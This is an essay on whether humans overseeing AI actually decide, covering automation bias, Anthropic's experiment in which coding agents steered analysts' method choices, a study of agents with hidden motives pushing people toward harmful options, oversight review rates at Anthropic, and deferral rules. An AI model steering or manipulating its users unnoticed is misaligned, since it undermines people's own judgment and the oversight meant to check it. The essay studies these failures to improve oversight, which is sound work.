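A human's approval protects patients only if the approver would have refused a bad proposal. Approving a good proposal without studying it does no harm in itself, but it becomes a problem when others count the approval as a safeguard. We therefore can't tell who effectively decides just by knowing who signs. Knowing how often the signer agrees with the software isn't enough either, because a doctor who agrees with a model in 98 percent of cases may have checked all of them or none.

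The refusal also has to take effect. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) gives the example of a physician who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion. If the software overrides her correction, she doesn't control the diagnosis, whatever her job title. Courts sometimes disregard job titles too, as the EU's Court of Justice did in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling on credit scores.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

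Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what a person needs in order to reduce the risks of a system they oversee. They name four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to tell when to step in and how.
- Self-control: the person can choose any of the available actions and carry it out, which requires staying attentive.
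- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly.

On their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. They add the fourth because a racist who oversees a university's admissions software could meet the first three and use his position to make the results worse.

Causal power excludes what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work. An option can be real but still unattractive. A worker who can halt an entire production line has that power even without a good reason to use it.

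The Wall Street Journal reported a case in 2023 that shows how hard it can be to tell whether a human is really deciding. An alert warned a cancer nurse in California that one of her patients might have sepsis. She was sure it was wrong. The software associated a high white blood cell count with infection, but this patient had leukaemia, which can also raise the count. Hospital rules allowed her to override the alert only with a doctor's approval, and she said she would face discipline if she was wrong. She followed the protocol and drew his blood.

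The nurse lacked most of the causal power, though she knew the fact that mattered most and nothing suggests that she lacked self-control or good intentions. She could phone a doctor, and if he answered quickly and listened, together they would meet all four conditions. If he always told nurses to follow the protocol, phoning him would be a pseudo-option. She could accept the alert alone but needed permission to reject it, and the threat of discipline also pushed her toward accepting it. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report after each override may accept an output because they can't think of a good enough explanation for rejecting it.

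So the people who wrote the protocol had most of the effective authority over that blood test. This arrangement may be sensible, since a blood test does little harm, untreated sepsis can kill, and nurses' overrides might be wrong more often than right. But a hospital with this arrangement can't also present the nurse as its human check on the software.

People seem to notice when they lack a real choice. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and were less causally connected to the crash than those who had one.

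A reviewer with only seconds per case can have the power to change the outcome and still decide very little. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm had flagged claims where the treatment didn't match the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine procedures.

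If ProPublica's figure is right, the doctors had no epistemic access, because nobody can learn anything about a patient in 1.2 seconds, however closely they pay attention. At that speed, 300,000 cases take 100 hours. Reading each file for five minutes would take 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for roughly 75 doctors over the two months. Whoever set the number of doctors therefore effectively ruled out reading the files.

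The four conditions work well for cases as clear as these two. They are less helpful when a reviewer has ten minutes, a good screen and the power to say no, because Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is enough. Such a reviewer may still miss most of the errors, and experiments are needed to find out whether she does.

### How readily people follow a machine

One reason she may miss them is the automation bias described earlier. Sterz and colleagues explain that good systems make it worse, because it is rational to pay attention to something else when software is nearly always right, and people become careless when nothing bad happens for a while. A doctor who reviews 50 outputs a day will encounter five errors a day if one output in ten is wrong, and she will learn to look for them. If only one in a thousand is wrong, she will encounter an error about once every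 20 working days, and will probably have stopped looking.

In a 2023 JAMA study by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 American hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Without help, they were right 73 percent of the time. Predictions from a sound model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, while predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased lowered it by 11. Showing the clinicians an image of what the biased model had relied on did not significantly reduce that loss. This is evidence against the view that doctors can spot a model's mistakes if it explains itself.

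Training doesn't reliably protect them either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each physician worked on six cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the physicians given faulty advice scored about 62 percent on the other three. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether they would have done better with no advice.

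The effect also appears outside medicine. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* summarises a study of 3,132 people in five experiments, released in July 2026 by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro. Participants answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. When they saw AI suggestions, which were all deliberately wrong, far fewer admitted ignorance. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying them for correct answers and penalising wrong ones barely helped.

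Expertise may not do much to prevent over-reliance on software. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professional mammogram readers examined cases with and without software that marks possible cancers. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it. Six people are too few to support a general rule, but the finding suggests that beginners are not the only ones who rely on software too much.

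### When experts can't tell that they are following

In these trials the advice was wrong, so following it was a mistake. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic used an experiment to examine the more basic question of whether experts who work with an AI agent are making their own choices. Anthropic published the paper on October 27, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*.

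Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* gives the fullest account of the design. Fifty analysts with experience in causal inference (finding causes in data) used the coding agent Claude Code to judge whether a fictional cooperative's advice programme for farms was effective and whether to expand it. They made four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. For example, they could measure a farm's productivity by its harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. A random draw had assigned each agent one option to favour in each choice. The agent had to argue for this option without distorting the data, and to back down if the evidence went against it. The analysts didn't know about the random draw or the agent's instructions.

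According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, people chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected without any influence. The rate at which they chose the agent's option ranged from 81 percent for which farms to include to 92 percent for the measure of productivity.

The 86 percent includes choices that the analysts would have made anyway. If no one picked an option merely because the agent opposed it, the random draw determined about 72 of every 100 choices. In the other 28, the analyst would have made the same choice whichever option the agent favoured. About half of these happened to match the agent's option, which accounts for the other 14 of the 86.

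Forming an opinion first gave analysts limited protection from the agent's influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference changed it in 60 percent of cases when the agent disagreed, and in only 6 percent when it agreed. Afterwards, 77 percent of the analysts used the agent's arguments in at least one explanation of their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent said where the arguments came from. Of those who answered the final questionnaire, 52 percent thought the recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's. Obozrevatel notes that the agent had swayed these analysts about as much as those who said the agent had led.

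People misjudge other influences in the same way. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The estate agents' valuations followed the false prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgment. So asking a doctor whether she made up her own mind is a poor way to find out whether she did.

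TecnoAndroid objects that people can follow a convincing and methodologically sound argument without giving up their intellectual independence. That is true, and none of the analysts made a mistake by following the agent, since both options were reasonable. But if the draw had given the agent the other option, most of them would have chosen and defended that one just as sincerely. The draw therefore had more effective authority over the method than they did. In ordinary use, a model's preference comes from its training instead of a draw, and possibly nobody chose it.

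The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to everyday work, because the researchers deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences and used only one task and one model. The agents also had less influence on the final recommendation. Among analysts whose agent favoured expanding the programme, 54 percent recommended expansion, compared with 36 percent of the others. In the researchers' main analysis, this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069 on a one-sided test). By then the analysts could compare their results with a threshold for success, although their earlier choices of method had helped produce those results.

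Working with the agent also seemed to help. The 50 analysts who used it took a median of 65 minutes, and 3 of them made serious errors of method. Another 11 analysts, who chose to work without an agent, took 90 minutes, and 6 of them made serious errors. But they were less experienced, so the agent may not explain the difference.

An agent with harmful aims can have a similar effect. The agents in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* had harmless preferences, but *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested agents with hidden motives to promote harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. People who talked to these agents moved towards the harmful options significantly more often than people who talked to a neutral agent.

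### Clinicians alone, AI alone and both together

If people follow bad advice so readily, a person and a model together may not do better than either alone. The standard reference, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in tasks that involved choosing between options, such as diagnosis. Combinations tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

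Later trials put language models in this position. The table gives three randomised ones, which used written cases.

| Trial | Task | Clinicians with usual resources | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024) | Diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues (2025) | Choosing tests and treatment | 36% | 43% | about 44% |
| Everett and colleagues (2025) | Diagnosis | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |

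In the first trial, 50 physicians could use the chatbot however they liked, and it barely improved their scores. Everett and colleagues designed the collaboration more carefully. Each of their 70 clinicians made a diagnosis, as did the model, and the software then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85 percent, and those who gave their own first scored 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

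These trials add to older evidence that the way software presents its output can determine whether doctors benefit from it. They don't show doctors improving on the model, since clinicians with AI and AI alone had statistically indistinguishable scores in both 2025 trials. A doctor could achieve such a result by correcting some of the model's errors and adding a few of her own, or by copying its answers. The average scores don't distinguish between these cases, although the doctor has much effective authority only in the first.

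The written cases also favour the models, because someone has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and typed up the answers. But the models in these trials were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the scores for AI alone are probably out of date.

### What judges did with their discretion

Researchers can find out whether people add anything to a model's output by looking at the cases in which people depart from it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, did this for American judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm recommended a decision based on the risk of misconduct, and the judges were free to override it. They often did, which made them a good test of effective authority.

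Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues got around this problem by studying courts that assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants, so the researchers could use the lenient judges' decisions to estimate how many of the people whom strict judges detained would have got into trouble.

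About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. The evidence on what set them apart is only suggestive, but they seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

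Most of these judges rejected outputs that they should have accepted, which is the opposite of the error the physicians in Pakistan made. An overseer needs to avoid both errors, but a rule that encourages overrides may reduce mistaken acceptances only by increasing mistaken rejections.

A judge may also have reasons unrelated to predicting misconduct. She might release a man despite a fairly high risk because he looks after his children alone, and a study that measures accuracy would count this against her if he missed a hearing. The same problem arises with the doctor who overrides a sepsis alert because her patient fears the drug more than the disease. Such reasons probably can't explain overrides that were mostly no better than random, unless judges have many of them. But a court should still ask the 90 percent why they used their discretion before taking it away.

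### Does human oversight legitimise flawed tools?

The legal scholar Ben Green turned this kind of evidence against the rules that require human oversight. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments worry that an algorithm may be inaccurate or unfair, so they allow it only if a person oversees its decisions.
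2. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably do this. They miss the algorithm's errors and override it when it is right.
3. The oversight therefore leaves much of the harm in place.
4. But because a person is there, the agency can present the tool as safe and adopt it without fixing it.
5. So the requirement can make things worse than having no such rule, because without it the agency would have had to defend the tool itself.

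Green adds that such rules move blame to frontline staff. Sterz and colleagues point out the irony that organisations often introduce an algorithm because people make too many mistakes, and then ask those same people to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

The weak point in Green's argument is the move from the second step to the third. People can oversee algorithms badly on average and still do it well in some settings, and Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which staff caught erroneous outputs. Sterz and colleagues would rather work out what makes oversight effective than give up on it, but this answers Green only if some remedy works.

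The obvious remedy is to give the person better information. Software can display a confidence level or withhold its output until the person has formed a view. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for a while before they decide seems to somewhat reduce the influence of the software's output, though people accept such systems less. Results have been uneven. Everett and colleagues found no clear benefit in letting clinicians assess the case first, and the analysts in Anthropic's trial often dropped opinions they had already stated. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* also recommends that agents present the arguments for both options. This seems more promising, since the analysts heard arguments for only one side.

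Training might help if it includes the software's failures. According to Sterz and colleagues, people who encounter a system's errors during training can become better at detecting them later. The course in Pakistan wasn't enough to prevent automation bias, which suggests that general lessons about AI can't replace practice with the specific tool. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* reviewed 58 articles and found frequent calls to teach doctors to detect AI errors, but no clear guidance on what competence doctors need or who should set the standard. Several of the articles also raised the concern that doctors will lose diagnostic skills they no longer practise, and with them the ability to check the software.

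Seeded errors are a way to measure oversight. Someone plants faulty outputs among the real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. Pistillo and colleagues note that the US already does something similar with airport screeners, who see images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and with clinical laboratories, which have to process samples whose true results only the tester knows. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report how many flawed proposals from AI agents their staff override. At Anthropic, software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' activity a week and people review about 50. Nobody has published a test of how well such reviewers catch what the software misses.

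Planting errors in a hospital could harm real patients, so it would be safer to use past cases or have a second clinician ready to step in. The test also needs enough errors to be informative. If staff catch 60 of 100, the true rate is probably between 50 and 70 percent. It may be lower in ordinary work, since people look harder when they suspect a test. Even so, a hospital that knows its staff catch about 60 percent of planted errors can decide whether the tool is safe enough with that level of protection, which it couldn't do if all it had was a policy requiring a clinician to review every output.

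Green proposes institutional review. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify why it is appropriate for the decision and show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could then examine that justification. The agency is the right party to bear this burden, though the process would be slow, and small hospitals may not have the staff to run the tests. Green is right about untested oversight. But where tests show that reviewers catch most errors without rejecting too many good outputs, the second step of his argument no longer holds, and the human check is a legitimate reason to allow an imperfect tool.

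### What the EU requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 addresses the companies that develop them. They have to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

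- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system, for example with a stop button

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people.

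Together, the two articles cover most of what Sterz and colleagues ask for. The power to override and stop the system is causal power, and understanding the system is epistemic access. The law contains almost nothing about intentions, although its heavy fines give organisations a reason to take the duty seriously. Employers can also influence intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that designing oversight as motivating and satisfying work could make people more likely to want to do it well.

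Sterz and colleagues find Article 14 a loose collection of requirements, some as concrete as a stop button and others very vague. They wonder why it mentions automation bias but no other psychological problem, such as exhaustion. They also note that it requires an understanding of the output but doesn't mention the input. This is a serious omission in medicine, because doctors need to know a model's inputs to override it well.

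It is doubtful that the Californian nurse would qualify as an overseer under Article 26, since she had no authority to dismiss the alert. The Cigna doctors had authority, but the articles set no explicit minimum review time. A court could reasonably hold that 1.2 seconds is incompatible with effective oversight, but it would have to define "effective" itself.

No court will do so soon. The two articles were due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. Amendments adopted that year postponed the date to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Until then, hospitals in the EU can treat the articles as a guide to good practice, but the Act doesn't oblige them to comply.

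### A minute to decide whether to fire

Armed forces face the same problem with much less time. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" with autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. American officials have explained that this requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but doesn't require a person to control it by hand.

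An older case shows that a person's presence may not be much of a safeguard. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software, which followed fixed criteria, had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and had not taught them enough about identifying false alarms.

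The crew could have held fire, but they had no way to find out within one minute that the software was wrong, and if it had been right, holding fire could have killed them. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, call "human in the loop" too weak a safeguard for such situations. They want people to be able to reject an output without disrupting the operation and to see what data and rules produced it, and they want doubtful cases to go automatically to a higher level of review. They would also never let an output launch an attack directly. The Patriot battery met this last requirement, because a person decided to fire. But it was operating without its full communications equipment, so the crew couldn't easily consult anyone with a wider view of the airspace. To give the crew's judgment a real chance of saving the jet, their commanders would have had to supply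 that equipment and better training beforehand.

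## Dividing cases between people and machines

Better training and equipment can improve how people use a machine's output. An organisation can also let software handle some cases and send the rest to staff.

### Levels of automation

The best-known way to describe how people and machines share work comes from research on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how operators control undersea vehicles from a distance, and proposed ten levels of automation. Later authors usually shorten them to something like this:

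| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and determines whether to inform the person |
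| 10 | Decides and acts without involving the person |

The approve arrangement described earlier is level 5, and the veto arrangement is level 6. In the 1970s, people tended to think that a system was either automated or not, and the levels showed that there were degrees in between. Critics complained that the scale doesn't tell designers which level to choose, but according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, its inventors never meant it to.

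A single scale of automation doesn't show which part of a job the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, graded four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Duke's sepsis software does nearly all of the gathering and analysis, has a small part in the choice and carries out no treatment. With a hospital infusion pump, a nurse works out the dose and the machine delivers it for hours. Both might fall near the middle of a single scale, even though the software can mislead a doctor about what is wrong with a patient and the pump can accurately deliver a dose that the nurse got wrong. Parasuraman and his co-authors advised designers to choose a level of automation for each function by considering its effects on the people involved, including their workload,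 alertness and skills.

The scale also suggests that every step up takes control away from people. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejected this trade-off. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) explains that he treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that designers should often aim for a lot of both. A phone camera, for instance, sets the focus and exposure, but the photographer still chooses what to photograph.

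These schemes describe how a system works in general, not which cases it should handle. The same software could sensibly clear one patient and pass the next to a doctor.

### When the machine keeps a case

Deferral is a rule by which a system passes a case to a person instead of deciding it. It works in four steps:

1. The system estimates the machine's expected loss on the case, which is the harm of each possible mistake multiplied by its probability.
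2. It estimates the person's expected loss on the same case.
3. It adds the cost of review to the person's figure, to cover her time and any delay.
4. The machine keeps the case if its own expected loss is no greater than that total. Otherwise the case goes to the person.

In symbols, the machine keeps the case when

L(machine) ≤ L(person) + cost of review.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of learning to defer for any number of experts, in which each case goes to whoever has the lowest sum of expected loss and consulting fee.

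Suppose that either software or a doctor can decide whether to treat a possible infection. A needless treatment counts as 10 points of harm, a missed infection as 90, and a review by the doctor as 1. The software takes the action with the lower expected loss, so it treats patients whose risk is above the treatment threshold, which is 10 percent with these values. The doctor misses 10 percent of infections and needlessly treats 10 percent of healthy patients. Ben has a 2 percent risk, so the software would leave him untreated, at an expected loss of 0.02 × 90 = 1.8. The doctor's expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × 90 for a possible miss plus 0.98 × 0.1 × 10 for a possible needless treatment, or 1.16. The review raises that to 2.16, which is more than 1.8, so the software keeps Ben's case.

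The table gives the results for Ben and two other patients, first at these costs and then with the cost of a miss doubled.

| Patient | Risk of infection | Cost of a miss | Software's expected loss | Doctor's expected loss plus review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1% | 90 | 0.9 | 2.08 | Software |
| Ben | 2% | 90 | 1.8 | 2.16 | Software |
| Cara | 40% | 90 | 6.0 | 5.2 | Doctor |
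| Ada | 1% | 180 | 1.8 | 2.17 | Software |
| Ben | 2% | 180 | 3.6 | 2.34 | Doctor |
| Cara | 40% | 180 | 6.0 | 8.8 | Software |

If a miss is counted as twice as harmful, Ben's case moves to the doctor, because the software would clear him and the doctor would probably notice an infection if he had one. Cara's case moves from the doctor to the software, because the software would treat her either way and so can't miss an infection, whereas the doctor sometimes would. Higher stakes therefore don't automatically mean that a person should decide. However, a real doctor who learned that misses were twice as harmful would probably start treating more readily, and then Cara's case might go back to the doctor.

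The rule also depends on how well the person would do, as well as on the machine's confidence. Even when its confidence is low, the machine should keep a case if the person would do worse. This is the main change from the earliest work, which *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces to a 1957 paper by Chow on classifiers that can decline to answer. In 2018 Madras and colleagues introduced "learning to defer", in which software also learns the strengths and biases of the person who gets the case. Mozannar and Sontag followed in 2020 with the first training method that provably approaches the best possible rule. Training such a system requires past cases with both the right answer and the person's answer.

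For years, researchers mostly tested these methods on simulated people. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI alone was right 92.0 percent of the time and the radiologists 91.9 percent. Ordinary deferral, which divides the cases between them, scored 92.0 percent, no better than the AI alone. The researchers then added a third option, sending the case to a radiologist who also sees the AI's output. The best version reached 97.5 percent and sent 38 percent of cases to people. That is a large gain, but the dataset is small. Different radiologists had also read different images, so the researchers had to pool their answers and treat them as one reader's. Those pooled answers may be more consistent than the answers of the one radiologist on duty.

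People's accuracy also changes during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses data in which the share of cases that mammogram readers caught fell from 78 percent to 66 percent over 100 readings in a row. In both papers, the deferral rule adjusts for such changes. Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right, and in tests with simulated experts it did better than ordinary deferral. But it can check the expert's answers only on cases it has sent her. If it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist, it gets no new evidence that she has recovered.

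### One radiologist or two

Sweden's MASAI trial tested a simpler division of labour on a much larger scale. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the country's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

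*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of scans each went to a single reader. That makes roughly 110 readings per 100 scans instead of 200, which fits the 44.2 percent fall in reading workload that the trial measured. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews all three of the trial's published analyses, the final one being *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

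| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These cancers are the best check on a system that reduces human attention, because they include those that a second reader might have caught. The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20 percent higher than without it. The rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. This result met the researchers' goal, but it does not establish the headline claim that AI "cuts" interval cancers.

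The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. For every 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more of them but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening. Some must have been dangerous tumours that radiologists found early. Others may never have harmed the women who had them, and detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis. The rise in sensitivity doesn't show how many were harmless, because finding harmless cancers raises sensitivity too. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which is somewhat reassuring because in-situ cancers haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. Sánchez notes that none of the analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

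The trial also changed two things at once, so while it shows that one radiologist with AI support can do at least as well as two without it on these measures, it doesn't show that one radiologist would be enough if the software only sorted the scans. Because a radiologist read every scan, the results don't support letting software clear women by itself.

### The AI interviews, the physician approves

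Google has tested a division of labour by task, in which AI interviews every patient and a physician approves every piece of advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, a restricted version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE. It interviews the patient by text but must not offer a diagnosis or recommend treatment for that patient. A second program checks each message for such advice and rewrites it if necessary. After the interview, the system writes a case note and drafts a message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and next steps. A physician reads these alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

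The researchers tried the system on 60 invented cases played by actors. Two groups of clinicians, one of early-career physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, did the same interviews under the same ban on advice. The AI kept to the ban in 90 percent of cases. It covered 64 percent of the warning signs on the examiners' checklists, compared with 40 and 52 percent for the two groups of clinicians. Supervising physicians accepted its message, with or without edits, in 93 percent of cases. Reviewing a case took them about 40 percent less time than a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study.

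The comparison probably favors the AI, since clinicians don't normally interview patients without giving any advice, and these clinicians had no training in doing so. Independent raters judged that the supervising physicians' edits improved the diagnosis in fewer than 7 percent of cases and made it worse in 22 percent. The physicians did consistently correct details that the AI had made up, but in this simulation their approval mostly served to make a physician responsible for the advice.

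The physician makes the decision using only the evidence the AI has collected. In one case, the AI left pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician who reads the transcript can catch an omission like this if the patient mentioned the pain, but the transcript won't contain answers to questions the AI never asked. In interviews afterwards, the supervising physicians complained that they had too few ways to contact the patient directly.

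A related version of AMIE has since interviewed real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, report on 100 adults who chatted with it before an urgent care appointment at a Boston clinic. This version could mention possible diagnoses, and a physician watched every chat live, ready to interrupt. No physician had to stop a chat for safety reasons. But if 3 percent of such chats were dangerous enough to stop, a sample of 100 would still have about a 5 percent chance of including none. The clinic also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. The study is encouraging about the interviews, but it can't show whether a physician reading the transcript later would catch what a live observer would.

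### Decide, ask or defer

A general-purpose language model can also be told to decide when to involve a person. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models the same medical records and let each model diagnose the patient, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. They presented each of 50 synthetic patients four times, with 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the evidence, for a total of 200 cases. They did not tell the models how much evidence was missing.

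At least two of the models chose differently in 137 of the 200 situations. When given all the evidence, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for additional information half of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis 92 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra passed cases to clinicians more often than Gemini did. The test settings differed slightly between the models, which may explain some of these differences. But a hospital that switched models could greatly change how many patients see a doctor without anyone intending it.

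Yang and Wu also tested whether the option to ask helps, by comparing Qwen's choices with those it made when it could only diagnose or abstain. The option reduced correct diagnoses from 105 to 78 and wrong ones only from 32 to 30. The facts Qwen chose to ask for also didn't lead to clearly more correct diagnoses than facts picked at random.

The result would look better if clinicians diagnosed those extra cases correctly at little cost, but the study didn't measure what happened after a model deferred a case. The instructions also didn't include the clinician's accuracy, the harm of a missed disease or the cost of a review. Without these figures, the models couldn't apply the deferral rule and could only judge whether the evidence seemed sufficient, evidently by different standards. When a model is told to defer if it is unsure, its training therefore largely determines which cases it passes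 to people.

### Authority over who sees what

Software that chooses which cases a person sees has some authority even if people make every final decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) defines authority as permission to turn a recommendation into a consequential decision or action, and counts reassigning work as one such action. On this definition, the MASAI software exercised authority when it sent a scan to one radiologist instead of two. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) discusses supply chains, where AI agents may order stock or plan deliveries. It describes the power to distribute tasks as the highest degree of influence over a system's behavior.

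*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes software that selects what information to show a person who always makes the decision, and holds that the software allocates "not authority but information". That is correct about formal authority. But as Zheng and colleagues point out, whoever controls the evidence and options that people see can shape a decision without having the final say. In Anthropic's experiment, the analysts also made every decision themselves, but their agents still changed most of the analysts' choices of method.

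There is still a good case for giving software this power. Specialists can't look at everything, so something has to determine what they look at, and the alternatives include the order in which patients arrive and how much they complain. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, while screening programmes are short of radiologists. MASAI suggests that software can direct their attention with little or no increase in the rate of interval cancers.

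The software's authority depends on how much discretion people leave it. In MASAI, people decided in advance that a case scoring 10 would go to two readers, and anyone can dispute that rule. A system that learns to defer has more discretion, because nobody has written down which patients it will handle itself. The language models in Yang and Wu's study had the most discretion, since they were given only a sentence describing each option.

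One way to limit this power is to let software add human review but never remove it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan as usual and the AI could send it to a group discussion even if neither had found anything. This protects patients from the software's misses, but it doesn't save the radiologists any work. *AllotNet* (2026), a proposal for allocating humanitarian aid, has a looser rule that lets the system build a queue for human review but not reject anyone. That rule protects people only if staff reach the end of the queue. If 300 families apply and staff have time to review 100 applications before the money runs out, the software has in effect rejected the 200 families at the back.

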